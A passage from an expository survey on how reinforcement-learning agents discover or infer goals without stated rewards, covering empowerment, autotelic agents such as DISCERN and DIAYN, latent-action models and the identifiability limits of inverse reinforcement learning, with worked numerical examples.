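Take a grid where the agent can sense its position and can move in four directions or stay put. In the open, the five actions lead to five different squares, so its empowerment is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. In a corner, walls block two of the moves and leave the agent where it is. It can then reach only three squares, for an empowerment of log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. Looking two steps ahead widens the gap in bits only slightly:

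| Position | Squares within one step | Empowerment | Squares within two steps | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the open | 5 | 2.32 bits | 13 | 3.70 bits |
| Beside one wall | 4 | 2.00 bits | 9 | 3.17 bits |
| In a corner | 3 | 1.58 bits | 6 | 2.58 bits |

An agent that maximises empowerment therefore leaves the corner. It also avoids getting stuck or destroyed, because its empowerment is zero once it can no longer affect anything it senses. A noisy television adds little to its empowerment, since it cannot influence the static, and a button that picks a random channel gives it little control over what appears.

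Salge and colleagues describe empowerment as a complement to curiosity, because it does not make an agent explore. An agent that already has many options has no incentive to look further, even if it knows little about the rest of the world. They also warn that an agent driven only by empowerment will not pursue a goal that people want if reaching it leaves the agent with few options. For example, it will not stay in a corner where its job is to wait.

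Empowerment quickly becomes impractical to calculate exactly. With five actions there are 5¹⁰, or nearly 10 million, sequences of ten steps, and noise makes the maximum harder to find. *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) notes that researchers often have to use approximations.

### Comparing drives with game scores and human play

Matusch, Ba and Hafner (2020), in *Evaluating Agents without Rewards*, investigated how closely such drives track a game's score and the way people play. They recorded existing agents and calculated each drive's value from the recordings, rather than training an agent on each drive.

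Seven agents played three Atari games for 100 million frames each. Four were curious agents, two of which also received the score. Of the other three, one maximised only the score, one acted at random and one did nothing. Five of the seven also played Minecraft, for 12 million frames each. The researchers shrank every image to 8 by 8 pixels with four levels of brightness so they could count how often each one appeared.

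The study compared three drives. Input entropy, −Σ p(x) ln p(x), is high if the agent sees many different images about equally often. Information gain measured how much an observer would learn about the game's rules from the recording. Empowerment measured the influence the agent actually used, not the most it could have had. Similarity to people was the number of distinct images seen by both the agent and human players, divided by the number seen by either.

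| Drive | Correlation with human similarity | Correlation with game score |
|---|---|---|
| Input entropy | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| Information gain | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| Empowerment | 0.66 | 0.41 |

Input entropy and information gain correlated more strongly with similarity to human play than game score did, whose correlation was 0.67. People may spend much of their time in a game exploring, whether or not it earns points.

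The figures come from only 26 pairings of agent and game. The agent that did nothing was at or near the bottom on every measure, which probably raised all the correlations. In Montezuma's Revenge, where points are hard to earn, the drives' correlations with the score were between 0 and 0.19. The measure of human similarity is based only on what players saw, not on what they did. Matusch and colleagues also did not know what instructions the human players were given.

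The correlations also don't show what would happen if an agent maximised one of these quantities. In Minecraft, the random agent had the highest input entropy, because moving the camera around produces many different images. An agent that maximised input entropy there might learn to do little besides move the camera.

### How an agent sets a goal and judges success

Curiosity and empowerment give an agent something to maximise but no particular result to aim for. Colas and colleagues call an agent "autotelic", from the Greek for "self" and "goal", if it generates and pursues its own goals. They define a goal as a pair (z, R), both parts of which an autotelic agent has to produce. Here z is a compact description of the goal, such as an image, a position or a sentence like "find a red object or a wooden one", and R is a function that measures progress towards it.

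The easiest source of goals is the agent's own past. Any image it has seen shows a situation that was possible at least once, so the agent can try to recreate that situation. Judging whether it has succeeded is harder, because the obvious method, comparing the current image with the goal image pixel by pixel, mostly measures differences that are irrelevant to the goal.

In the Atari game Seaquest, the player steers a submarine among fish. If the submarine covers 10 pixels and the fish cover 200, a submarine in the wrong place makes at most 20 pixels differ from the goal image. That number is the same whether the submarine has missed by its own length or by the width of the screen, so the agent can't tell whether it is getting closer. The fish can change up to 400 pixels without any action by the agent.

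Warde-Farley, Van de Wiele and colleagues (2018), in *Unsupervised Control through Non-Parametric Discriminative Rewards*, introduced an agent called DISCERN that learns its own measure of success from observations and actions alone. It trains two things together, a goal-conditioned policy and a function that rewards the policy for reaching its goal:

1. The agent keeps a buffer of past observations and regularly replaces some of them with newer ones. It picks a goal image from the buffer at random.
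2. The goal-conditioned policy acts for a fixed number of steps. It gets no reward until the last step.
3. A network converts the final image and the goal image into lists of numbers. The reward is the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is 1 if they point in the same direction. Negative values count as 0.
4. The agent draws several other images from the buffer as decoys. It trains the network to pick out the true goal from among them, given only the final image.
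5. In some episodes, the agent replaces the goal with an image from near the end of that episode, and treats the episode as a success. This gives it examples of goals it has reached, even when it missed the one it was aiming for.

As the agent improves, it reaches new situations, which enter the buffer as new goals. The goals therefore get harder without anyone ordering them by difficulty.

The fourth step comes from maximising the mutual information between the goal s_g and the final state s_T:

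I(s_g; s_T) ≥ H(s_g) + E[log q(s_g | s_T)]

Here q is the probability the network assigns to the true goal. Warde-Farley and colleagues compare this to a game in which one player sees a picture and acts, and the other must guess the picture from the result. With three decoys, the true goal gets a probability of 25% if the network finds all four candidates equally similar to the final image. If the similarity is 0.9 for the true goal and 0.1 for each decoy, DISCERN's formula gives the true goal a probability of about 89%.

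The network learns to ignore the fish because the agent cannot move them to match the goal image, so their final positions give almost no information about which goal the agent was pursuing. The submarine's position is very informative because the agent controls it.

Mutual information alone would not ensure that the agent reaches its goals. An agent that always produced picture B when its goal was A, and A when its goal was B, would make the goal just as easy to guess as one that produced the right picture. DISCERN avoids this by using the same network for the goal image and the image the agent produces, so an exact match always gets the highest reward.

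In Seaquest and Montezuma's Revenge, DISCERN learned to reach a large share of the goals in a fixed test set. A goal counted as reached if the player's character ended within 10% of the playable area of its position in the goal image. Agents that used pixel distance or one of two other learned similarity measures did not reliably reach goals in either game.

Results on other tasks were mixed. With a pole balanced on a cart, DISCERN learned to match the cart's position but not the pole's angle. No method achieved much with a simulated arm that had to manipulate objects. In a 3D maze, DISCERN learned to line up the walls and horizon with those in the goal image, but not to go to where the image was taken.

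### Learning skills that look different

An agent can also practise without any picture of what it should achieve. Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, gave an agent a set of numbered skills that initially meant nothing. Their method, DIAYN, picks a skill z at random for each episode and trains a second network, the discriminator, to guess the skill from the states the agent visits. The agent's reward is

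r = log q(z | s) − log p(z)

where q is the discriminator's probability for the true skill in state s, and p is the probability of picking that skill. With six skills, p is 1/6. A state that lets the discriminator identify the skill with 90% confidence earns ln(0.9 × 6), or about 1.69. A state where it can only guess earns 0, and one that makes it only 5% confident in the true skill earns about −1.20. Each skill therefore moves towards states that the others do not visit.

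The discriminator could distinguish two skills that are almost the same, for example if they ended a centimetre apart. DIAYN counters this by also rewarding each skill for acting as randomly as possible. A skill that acts randomly has to stay well away from the others for the discriminator to recognise it.

A simulated cheetah learned to run forwards and backwards at several speeds, do flips and fall over. A four-legged "ant" learned to jump and to walk along many kinds of curve, though no skill walked in a straight line. In two classic control tasks, the agent learned some skills that solved the task without ever receiving the task's reward, but someone still had to check which skills did. Starting from the best skill also sped up later training on harder tasks, not counting the time spent on unsupervised practice. The skills can also help an agent imitate others, which matters when it has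 to work out what someone else is trying to do.

### Learning which actions lead where

Contrastive reinforcement learning trains an agent to recognise which future states tend to follow from an action. Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, take a state and action from the agent's records and pair them with a state that came later in the same episode. They also pair them with a state from a random point in the records. A network called the critic learns to tell the real pairs from the random ones. They proved that the ideal critic f satisfies

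exp f(s, a, g) = p(g later | s, a) / p(g)

The top of the fraction is the probability of finding the agent in state g at a later time, with nearer times counting more. The bottom, p(g), is how common g is overall. Suppose an agent's records imply a 30% probability of ending up in the kitchen after turning left, 10% after turning right, and 5% overall. The ratios are 6 and 2, so an agent whose goal is the kitchen should turn left. p(g) does not affect the choice because it is the same for both actions. The agent learns from its own records how easily it can get from one state to another, so it needs no hand-made measure of distance.

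Most earlier networks in reinforcement learning had two to five layers. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) used this approach to train contrastive agents with up to 1,024 layers, without demonstrations or a hand-designed reward for making progress. Compared with four-layer networks, networks of up to 64 layers increased the number of time steps, out of 1,000, that the agent spent near its goal by a factor of two to five for robot arms, more than 20 in long mazes, and more than 50 for some tasks with a simulated humanoid. These factors are large partly because agents with shallow networks spent so little time near the goal.

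Performance often improved in jumps as the networks got deeper. With four layers, the humanoid fell over or threw itself towards the goal. With 16 it walked upright, and with 256 it learned to vault over a wall. In one maze, the agent had to move away from the goal to get around a wall. The four-layer critic seemed to rate places there by their straight-line distance from the goal, while the 64-layer critic had learned the shape of the maze. The deep agents beat standard goal-reaching methods on eight of ten tasks.

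Wang and colleagues also tested whether the deeper networks explored better or learned more from the same experience. They had one agent collect data and trained both a deep and a shallow network on it. The deep network did much better than the shallow one when the collecting agent used a deep network. When the collecting agent used a shallow network, both did badly, which suggests that extra depth could not make up for missing experience. Greater depth also brought little or no benefit in preliminary tests on fixed datasets.

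### Choosing what to practise

An agent that picks its goals at random wastes time on those it already finds easy and those it cannot achieve. It can instead choose by learning progress, which is how much its success rate on a goal is improving. If its success rate has stayed at 95% on one goal and at 0% on another, but has risen from 20% to 35% on a third, it should practise the third. In *Automatic Exploration of Textual Environments with Language-Conditioned Autotelic Agents*, Teodorescu and Yuan (2022) describe how such an agent could move from easy goals to harder ones until it had mastered every skill within its reach. They stress that this depends heavily on how the agent represents its goals.

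Language can describe a huge range of goals, including ones that no single image could capture, but an agent cannot try them all to measure its progress. In *MAGELLAN* (2025), an agent built on a language model learns to predict its own progress and uses the predictions to choose which goals to pursue. Because the agent starts with knowledge from human text, its choices are weaker evidence of unaided discovery than DISCERN's.

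### Whether the agent has found its own objective

Critics can object that none of these agents found its objective unaided, because designers chose the drive and the range of possible goals. The choice of drive matters a great deal, since curiosity can send an agent into an unexplored corner, while empowerment would make it leave. Seemingly technical choices matter too. The empowerment formula in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) includes a "sensor" that selects which parts of the future state the agent seeks to control. If an agent on the grid could sense only its row, moving left or right would no longer count as an option. Its empowerment would then be log₂ 3 in the open and 1 bit in a corner, and it would have no reason to move away from a wall at the left or right edge.

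An agent that is given its goals can discover a strategy for reaching them, but it doesn't discover an objective. Wang and colleagues' agents received goals, such as positions in a maze, from a space that the researchers had defined. Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues likewise treat the choice of goals as a separate problem from the one they solve.

Researchers who work on autotelic agents accept that designers build in the drive, but they distinguish the rule for generating goals from the goals themselves. Colas and colleagues point out that children also explore because of motivations they did not choose, yet invent problems of their own. In their view, designers can often make an agent that receives goals from outside autotelic by moving goal generation into the agent. DISCERN fits this description. It had only a general rule, to reach outcomes from which its goals could be identified. From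 this it learned which parts of the image it could control, without being told that a submarine existed or that its position mattered.

*Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning* (2025) similarly distinguishes agents that plan and evaluate their own learning from agents that rely on a mechanism programmed by people to do this. By that standard, DISCERN is only partly independent, because a fixed rule picks its goals at random from the buffer.

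The reply succeeds for particular goals, which an agent can find without anyone listing them. But the agent still needs a criterion that exists before learning starts, as Petersen's argument predicts. A drive to master many goals also doesn't determine which of them an agent should pursue once it can reach them all. Warde-Farley and colleagues suggest adding a higher-level policy, trained on an external reward, to choose goals for DISCERN.

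## Inferring goals from the behaviour of others

An agent that can reach many goals still needs a reason to choose among them, and the behaviour of other agents may provide evidence. Someone who fills a kettle every morning probably wants a hot drink. Inverse reinforcement learning makes this inference precise by searching for a reward that would explain the behaviour. The problem predates its name, and *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces it to Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether the cost function a controller was minimising could be inferred from the best way of controlling the system. Economists took up similar questions in the 1970s to work out people's utility functions from their choices.

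### Choices as noisy evidence

People make mistakes, so many methods assume that they are noisily rational, meaning that they are more likely to choose better actions but don't always do so. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, describe the standard model, which is equivalent to

P(a | s) = exp(β·Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β·Q(s, a′))

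Here Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards, and the sum covers every available action a′. The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better action. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they come closer to always choosing the best action.

Suppose a person walks into a kitchen and can turn left to the kettle or right to the fridge. If they want tea, turning left is worth 1 and turning right 0. If they want milk, the values are reversed. With β = 2, a person who wants tea turns left with probability e²/(e² + 1), or 88%, and a person who wants milk turns left 12% of the time. A learner that initially considers both goals equally likely should be 88% confident that the person wants tea after seeing one left turn. After a second left turn the next morning, it should be 98% confident. If β were only 0.5, the first left turn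 would raise its confidence to just 62%.

How often someone makes a choice also indicates how strongly they prefer it. The odds of turning left rather than right are exp(β × the difference in Q), so if someone turns left 73% of the time, β times the difference is about 1. But the learner can't tell whether both are 1, or whether β is 2 and the difference is 0.5.

In longer tasks, the learner multiplies the probabilities of all the actions it has seen. Many methods use a closely related model, maximum causal entropy, in which people maximise their reward plus a bonus for varying their actions.

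### What an onlooker lacks

The kitchen example assumes that the learner knows which actions the person could take, which one they took and what each leads to. Cao and colleagues show that a learner can estimate most of this from a long record, by counting how often the person takes each action in each state and what happens next. But it can only count actions it can identify, and a camera records a hand closing around a cup without recording the commands that moved the muscles.

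The person's body and viewpoint also differ from the learner's. A robot with wheels and a gripper cannot copy the movement of five fingers, and it sees the cup from across the room instead of from above. No one marks which behaviour is worth copying either, and an hour of kitchen video may show someone cooking, scratching an ear, dropping a spoon and looking for their keys.

A teacher would make the goal clearer. *Pedagogical Demonstrations and Pragmatic Learning in Artificial Tutor-Learner Interactions* (Caselles-Dupré, Chetouani and Sigaud, 2022) illustrates this with a game in which an agent draws two coloured balls. Drawing orange then orange, or pink then orange, achieves goal 1. Drawing orange then pink achieves both goal 1 and goal 2, so a learner cannot tell which goal the agent had in mind. The researchers trained one artificial tutor to make its goal easy to guess as well as to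 achieve it. To demonstrate goal 1, this tutor drew pink then orange, which avoids the ambiguous sequence and reveals the goal on the first draw. Its learners learned faster and could predict the goal from every demonstration.

An agent that was only pursuing goal 1 would have no reason to avoid the ambiguous sequence. The game is very small, but a robot has the same problem when it watches someone who isn't trying to teach it.

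### Recovering actions from video

Latent-action models address the missing action labels. They learn a code for what happened between two frames of a video, using two networks:

1. An inverse dynamics model receives a frame and the one after it, and produces a short code.
2. A forward model receives only the first frame and the code, and predicts the second frame.
3. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the error in this prediction.

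If the code can take only eight values, it holds three bits, far too few to describe a whole image. The best use of those bits is to record what changed, which often depends on the action.

*Hierarchical Latent Action Model* (2026) traces how the method spread from games to robots. In 2024, LAPO inferred actions from recordings of games, and Genie used such codes to make a generated game world playable. In 2025, LAPA used the codes in place of action labels to train models that turn images and instructions into robot movements. Other recent systems, including AdaWorld (2025), use the codes to train world models.

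At first, the agent doesn't know which action each code stands for. In a game with four moves, there are 24 ways to match codes to buttons, even if the model has learned exactly one code per move. An agent with access to the controls could find the right match itself by pressing each button and seeing which code its inverse dynamics model assigns to the result. This works only if the agent controls the same kind of body as the one in the video. With a different body, it must also learn which of its own movements has the same effect as each movement in the video.

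In practice, robot systems rely on people for this step. *GeoLAM* (2026) learns its codes from unlabelled videos of people, then trains a robot's policy on demonstrations with labelled actions. *WALA Learning Executable Latent Actions from Action-Labeled Demonstrations and Action-Free Videos* (2026) also needs labelled robot actions to turn its codes into movements the robot can carry out. According to *LAFP* (2026), studies consistently find that labelling about 10% of the data significantly improves later imitation. *RepWAM* (2026) notes that LAPO adapts its policies using limited supervision or reward.

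The codes can also capture the wrong changes. *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It* (2026) points out that models trained on first-person video tend to encode camera movement. When the wearer's head turns, nearly every pixel changes, whereas a hand closing around a cup changes only a few. A model that minimises its total error will therefore use a short code mainly for head movement. With a longer code, the inverse dynamics model may copy so much of the next frame into the code that the forward model can reproduce that frame without learning about the action.

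*LAFP* summarises several remedies. CoMo gives the inverse dynamics model the difference between the two frames instead of the whole second frame, which makes copying harder. UniVLA uses language and features from a pretrained vision network to focus on changes relevant to the task. LAOF uses optical flow, a measure of how each part of the image moves. All three add assumptions about which changes matter, and UniVLA also uses human descriptions of the task.

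*ReLAP* (November 2026) addresses errors that build up over time. Most earlier models learn from single steps. A model that predicts each step correctly 95% of the time and never recovers from a mistake would still be on track after 20 steps only 36% of the time. *ReLAP* therefore trains its codes on sequences in which the model has to continue from its own earlier predictions.

Even perfect codes would reveal only what someone did. The learner would still have to work out what they were trying to achieve.

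### Inferring a goal from one demonstration

In *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference*, Wantlin, Zheng and Eysenbach (2026) trained agents to infer a goal from a single demonstration and pursue it without further learning. They assume that the single state a demonstrator is trying to reach can sum up its behaviour. The agent then has to identify only that state, which is much easier than finding a reward for every situation.

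The agent prepares by practising on its own, without demonstrations or rewards from outside:

1. It estimates how often it has visited different parts of its world, and picks the state in its records that looks rarest as its next goal.
2. It tries to reach that state with a goal-conditioned policy, which it trains by contrastive reinforcement learning with a bonus for varied actions.
3. It trains another network to guess, from the states and actions along the way, which goal it was pursuing. It can check the guess because it chose the goal.

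At test time, the agent receives one demonstration, uses the network to infer the goal, and gives that goal to its policy. The correct inference follows from Bayes' rule:

P(g | τ) ∝ P(g)·exp(Σ r_g(sₜ, aₜ)) / Z_g

Here τ is the demonstration, r_g is the reward for goal g, and Z_g is a normalising term that sums how well every possible behaviour would do at that goal. Z_g is large for easy goals, so the agent discounts success that almost any behaviour would have achieved.

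Suppose someone spends six steps in a hallway and four in an attic, and each goal earns a reward of 1 for every step in its location. The hallway goal earns more reward, but nearly every route goes through the hallway, so Z might be e⁵ for the hallway and only e¹ for the attic. The scores are then e⁶/e⁵ = e¹ for the hallway and e⁴/e¹ = e³ for the attic. If both goals were equally likely in advance, the attic now has a probability of 88%. The agent doesn't need to calculate Z, which is hard, because its network learns from practice runs that even an agent heading for the attic spends a lot of time in the hallway.

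Wantlin and colleagues proved that a common alternative, the forward-backward (FB) representation, can get this wrong. FB infers a reward from how often the demonstrator visits each state, without correcting for difficulty. In their counterexample, an agent starts in room A. It can stay there, or try to move to room B, which works half the time. It can never leave B. A demonstrator who wants to be in B keeps trying to get there, and its discounted share of time in A is

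(1 − γ)/(1 − γ/2)

With a discount γ of 0.5, this is two-thirds. FB therefore gives A a reward of two-thirds and B a reward of one-third, which makes staying in A the best policy, the opposite of what the demonstrator did. This error occurs whenever γ is below two-thirds. Many applications use a higher discount, but the error can still occur if the goal is harder to reach. If each attempt to reach B worked only 1% of the time, the error would occur at any γ below about 0.99.

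The researchers also proved that their own method infers the correct distribution of goals if the demonstrator fits the model of noisy goal-seeking and the agent's policy has become optimal. The proof therefore doesn't guarantee success with an ordinary person or a partly trained agent.

The researchers tested the method on a simulated arm that reaches for a target (after 20 million steps of practice), an arm that pushes an object (60 million) and a four-legged "ant" (30 million). An expert policy then demonstrated 2,000 goals for each task, and the researchers measured what share of the expert's reward the imitator earned. The new method beat FB on all three tasks, even when FB trained on 2,000 recordings of the expert. The new method's score on the reaching task was almost perfect. On the pushing task, most of the shortfall came from wrong guesses about the goal, since the agent matched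 the expert when told the true goal. The ant's shortfall probably came mostly from differences between the goals it had practised and those in the test.

The agents also imitated an ant that ran forward, jumped or did flips, and their losses were smaller than FB's. A position cannot describe a flip, so goals had to include speed and rotation. Training for these tasks took 600 million steps.

The test conditions favoured the method. Wantlin and colleagues trained the experts for the main tests with a similar algorithm, gave the expert and the imitator the same body, and included the expert's actions in the demonstrations. They also used only one random seed for each type of policy, so the results don't show how much luck mattered. Most importantly for unsupervised discovery, although the agent learns its skills without curated data, someone still has to supply a demonstration at test time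 and decide that it is worth copying, and that choice determines which goal the agent pursues.

### Preferences in the state people leave behind

An agent can learn something about people's goals even if it never sees them act. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) imagine a robot that arrives in a room with an unbroken vase. Alice, who lives there, asks it to go to a purple door but forgets to tell it not to break the vase, which is on the shortest route. Alice has been walking around this room for some time. If she didn't care about the vase, she would probably have broken it by now, so its survival is evidence that she wants it intact.

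To make this inference, the robot considers every past that could have led to what it sees:

P(s₀ | θ) = Σ P(past, s₀ | θ)

Here s₀ is the state the robot finds and θ is a set of weights on features such as the number of broken vases. The sum covers every sequence of states and actions that ends in s₀, where Alice chooses her actions according to the noisy-rationality model. The robot looks for the weights that make s₀ most likely.

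Suppose Alice has crossed the room ten times and could choose each time between two equally short routes, one of which would break the vase. If she didn't care about the vase, it would survive with probability (½)¹⁰, or about 0.1%. If she cared and chose the safe route 95% of the time, it would survive with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. A robot that started out 50% confident that she cares and then found the vase intact should become 99.8% confident. If she had crossed the room only once, it should be 66% confident. The room would look the same whether or not she liked walking on carpets, so the robot learns nothing about that.

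Shah and colleagues tested their algorithm in five small grid worlds. In one, the robot had no task but found two apples in a basket near some apple trees. It inferred that Alice wanted apples in the basket and started picking them. In another, one of two batteries was missing and a toy train was running. The robot inferred that Alice had used the battery to power the train, and it kept the train running. Robots that only avoided changing things, or avoided making parts of the world unreachable, did not pick apples. They also let the train stop unless the task reward explicitly covered it.

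The fifth world exposed a limitation, because the robot broke the vase. The vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken, so it would have survived whether or not she cared about it. The robot did better when it didn't know where Alice had started. It then considered more possible pasts, including some in which she could have broken the vase, and so it avoided the vase.

The robot also has to assume how long Alice has been acting. It learns little if it assumes too short a time, but if it assumes too long a time, it still learns what to avoid and may miss what she wants done. For example, if it assumes that Alice took 100 steps to collect two apples, it may infer that she hardly cares about apples, because she could have collected many more.

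The method assumes that people caused what they value. People value oxygen in the atmosphere, for example, but their actions did not put it there, so the robot would not infer that preference. The researchers also supplied the list of features and the rules of each world. Without those rules, a robot could not tell whether Alice had protected the vase or the vase was just hard to break.

It is impossible to add up every possible past in a larger world. Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, sample likely pasts instead. As Lindner and Shah (2021) explain in an article of the same name, the agent first acts at random in a simulator and learns to compress each state into a list of features. It then repeats these steps:

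1. Starting from the observed state, it predicts which action came just before and which state that action came from. It continues backwards to build a likely past.
2. It runs its current policy forwards to see what an agent with the current estimate of the reward would do.
3. It raises the reward for features that are more common in the likely pasts, and lowers it for features that are more common in the forward runs.
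4. It retrains its policy on the new reward, and its backward model on the actions of that policy.

When the two sets of runs match, the estimated reward would probably lead to the observed state. From one snapshot of a simulated cheetah balancing on its front leg, the agent learned a rough version of the skill, although its head sometimes touched the ground. It also learned to move forward from single snapshots of moving robots. These snapshots included joint speeds, so they held more information than a photograph. The researchers judged the balancing by watching videos because they had no score for it.

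The state of a lived-in room is less curated than a demonstration, because nobody arranges the room to teach a robot. The cheetah snapshot was less natural, since the researchers took it from a policy that already had the skill. Even a correct inference gives the agent only a belief about what someone wants, and whether the agent adopts that goal depends on how it is designed.

### Rewards that behaviour cannot separate

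Different rewards can lead to exactly the same behaviour, so no amount of watching can tell them apart. The best-known case is potential shaping, which changes a reward R to

R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the current state, s′ is the next state, and Φ assigns each state an arbitrary number. Over a long run, the amount added on arriving in a state cancels the amount subtracted on leaving it, so only −Φ of the starting state remains, which doesn't depend on what the agent does next.

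Suppose a person can keep a room cold or warm, with γ = ½. Under R, they earn 1 for each step that ends in warmth. Now set Φ to 2 for warm and 0 for cold:

| Step | R | R′ |
|---|---|---|
| Cold to warm | 1 | 2 |
| Warm to warm | 1 | 0 |
| Warm to cold | 0 | −2 |
| Cold to cold | 0 | 0 |

R describes someone who enjoys being warm. R′ describes someone who enjoys warming up, gets nothing from staying warm and dislikes cooling down. Under both rewards, heating a cold room at once is better than waiting one step, and keeping a warm room warm is better than letting it cool and reheating it, each by exactly 1. The two people therefore behave identically.

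Cao and colleagues counted how much remains unknown when the learner knows a noisy policy perfectly. With n states and k actions, the reward consists of n × k numbers, but the policy provides only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. With 10 states and four actions, the learner has 30 of the 40 numbers it needs. The missing 10 are the long-term values of the states. The learner can choose any values for these, and exactly one reward explains the behaviour for each choice.

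Skalse and colleagues worked out which rewards remain possible with unlimited data of different kinds:

| What the learner knows | Which rewards it cannot separate |
|---|---|
| A noisily rational person's policy in every state | Those that differ by potential shaping, or by moving reward between possible outcomes of an action without changing the average |
| What that person does from the usual starting points | The same, plus any differences in situations the person can never reach |
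| All the best actions in every state | All rewards with the same best actions |
| What a perfect agent does from the usual starting points | The same, plus many differences in places that the agent chooses not to visit |

Noise can therefore make behaviour more informative. If a person always turns left, we can infer only that left is at least as good as right. If they turn left 88% of the time and we know β, we can also infer how much better left is.

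This ambiguity is often harmless, because every reward consistent with the noisy person's policy will produce a good policy for the same environment. But it can matter when the environment changes. Suppose pressing a button turns on a red or a blue light with equal probability. A reward of 1 for either colour gives the same average as a reward of 2 for red and 0 for blue. If the button later produces red 90% of the time, the first reward still averages 1, but the second averages 1.8. Skalse and colleagues proved that if rewards can depend on the outcome in this way, the inferred reward may be completely wrong wherever the new environment works differently.

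### Learning from several environments and discount rates

A learner can rule out many of these rewards by observing agents with the same preferences under different conditions. Cao and colleagues proved that a learner can recover the reward shared by two noisily rational agents, up to an added constant that doesn't affect behaviour, if the agents have different discount rates or act in sufficiently different environments. Suppose a second person in the heated room cares only about the next step and has β = 1. When the room is cold, this person turns on the heating 73% of the time under R and 88% under R′, so the learner can now tell the rewards apart.

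To identify the reward from several agents, their environments have to differ in the right way. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for this. A learner can check it using the rank of a matrix, which measures how many independent facts the agents provide. The paper also shows when data from several agents are good enough to train an optimal agent for a new environment, even if the reward stays ambiguous.

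A learner can do better still if it can choose the environments. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) proved that a learner free to set any rules for how actions lead to new states can recover the reward as fully as is theoretically possible, with a number of experiments that grows only logarithmically. A household robot could try something similar by moving the milk and seeing whether people go to its new place, but it could not redesign the whole kitchen, and it would be experimenting on the people who live there.

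These methods work less well if the learner doesn't know the agents' discount rates, which describe how much they care about the future. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons (2024)* tested this in small simulated worlds by trying discount rates in steps of 0.01. With only two experts in the simplest world, every pair of discount rates had a reward that explained both experts perfectly, but about 40% of those rewards generalised badly to new tasks. With all the experts designed for each world, only the true discount rates fitted. Observing more experts who value the future differently can therefore help, provided they share the same reward.

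### When people's errors are unknown too

All these results assume that the learner knows how people turn their preferences into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, remove that assumption. They describe a person by a reward and a planner, which is a rule that converts any reward into a policy. They prove that for any reward and any policy, some planner converts that reward into that policy, so a learner that sees only the policy cannot rule out any reward.

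Suppose someone makes tea every morning. Three explanations predict all of their behaviour:

- A rational planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else.
- An anti-rational planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else. This person hates tea and always does what they hate.
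- An indifferent planner produces the same behaviour whatever the reward is, and the reward is always 0. This person makes tea without wanting anything.

The noisy-rationality formula has the same problem for a single choice, because changing the sign of both β and Q leaves β·Q, and therefore every probability, unchanged. Observing the person in more environments doesn't help, since all three explanations can fit the new behaviour too. For any policy the learner follows, there is a possible reward under which its loss is at least half the largest loss any policy could have under any reward.

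Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't work either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. For each of the three explanations, that program is little longer than a description of the person's behaviour, and no explanation can have a much shorter one, because it must reproduce the behaviour. Reversing a sensible explanation takes only two minus signs, so "likes tea and is mostly rational" is about as simple as "hates tea and is mostly anti-rational".

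An accurate explanation is probably longer than the three above, because it has to describe human biases in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann support this part of their argument with examples rather than a proof. Their measure of simplicity also depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the right explanation is the shortest.

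"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" concludes that the learner needs "normative assumptions" about what people value or how they reason, which it cannot get from observation alone. For example, designers could assign a 99% prior probability to people being mostly rational and 1% to their being mostly anti-rational. If the two explanations predict the same behaviour, the odds will stay at 99 to 1 however much behaviour the learner observes. The learner then favours the first explanation only because of the designers' assumption, although that assumption may be reasonable.

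A poor assumption about human error can make the learner confidently wrong. Suppose someone wants to give up smoking but smokes every morning. With β = 2 and a difference of 1 in value, the noisy-rationality model multiplies the odds that they want to smoke by e², or about 7.4, each morning. After ten mornings, the odds have risen by a factor of about 485 million. The model treats each cigarette as an independent choice that could have gone wrong by chance, but the person is making the same mistake every day.

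A better model would allow for temptation. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work in which Owain Evans and colleagues infer people's preferences together with specific biases, such as planning only a few steps ahead or giving too much weight to immediate rewards. A learner with such a model could take account of other behaviour, such as the person throwing away their cigarettes the night before. But designers must decide which biases to include, and calling something a bias involves a judgement about what the person really wants.

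People constantly infer one another's goals from behaviour and often reach the same conclusions. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people must therefore share assumptions they did not learn from observation. A model pretrained on human text might learn some of these assumptions from how people explain each other's behaviour, but it would then rely on people's interpretations of behaviour as well as the behaviour itself.

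## How AI systems do in games with no stated goal

A video game without instructions still has a definite goal in its code, but an agent has nobody to watch to learn what it is. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) uses 135 such games to test whether AI models can work out both the goal and how to achieve it. In March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. By September, another model had scored 99.9%, but only with test software that preserved its earlier reasoning.

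### What the player sees and does

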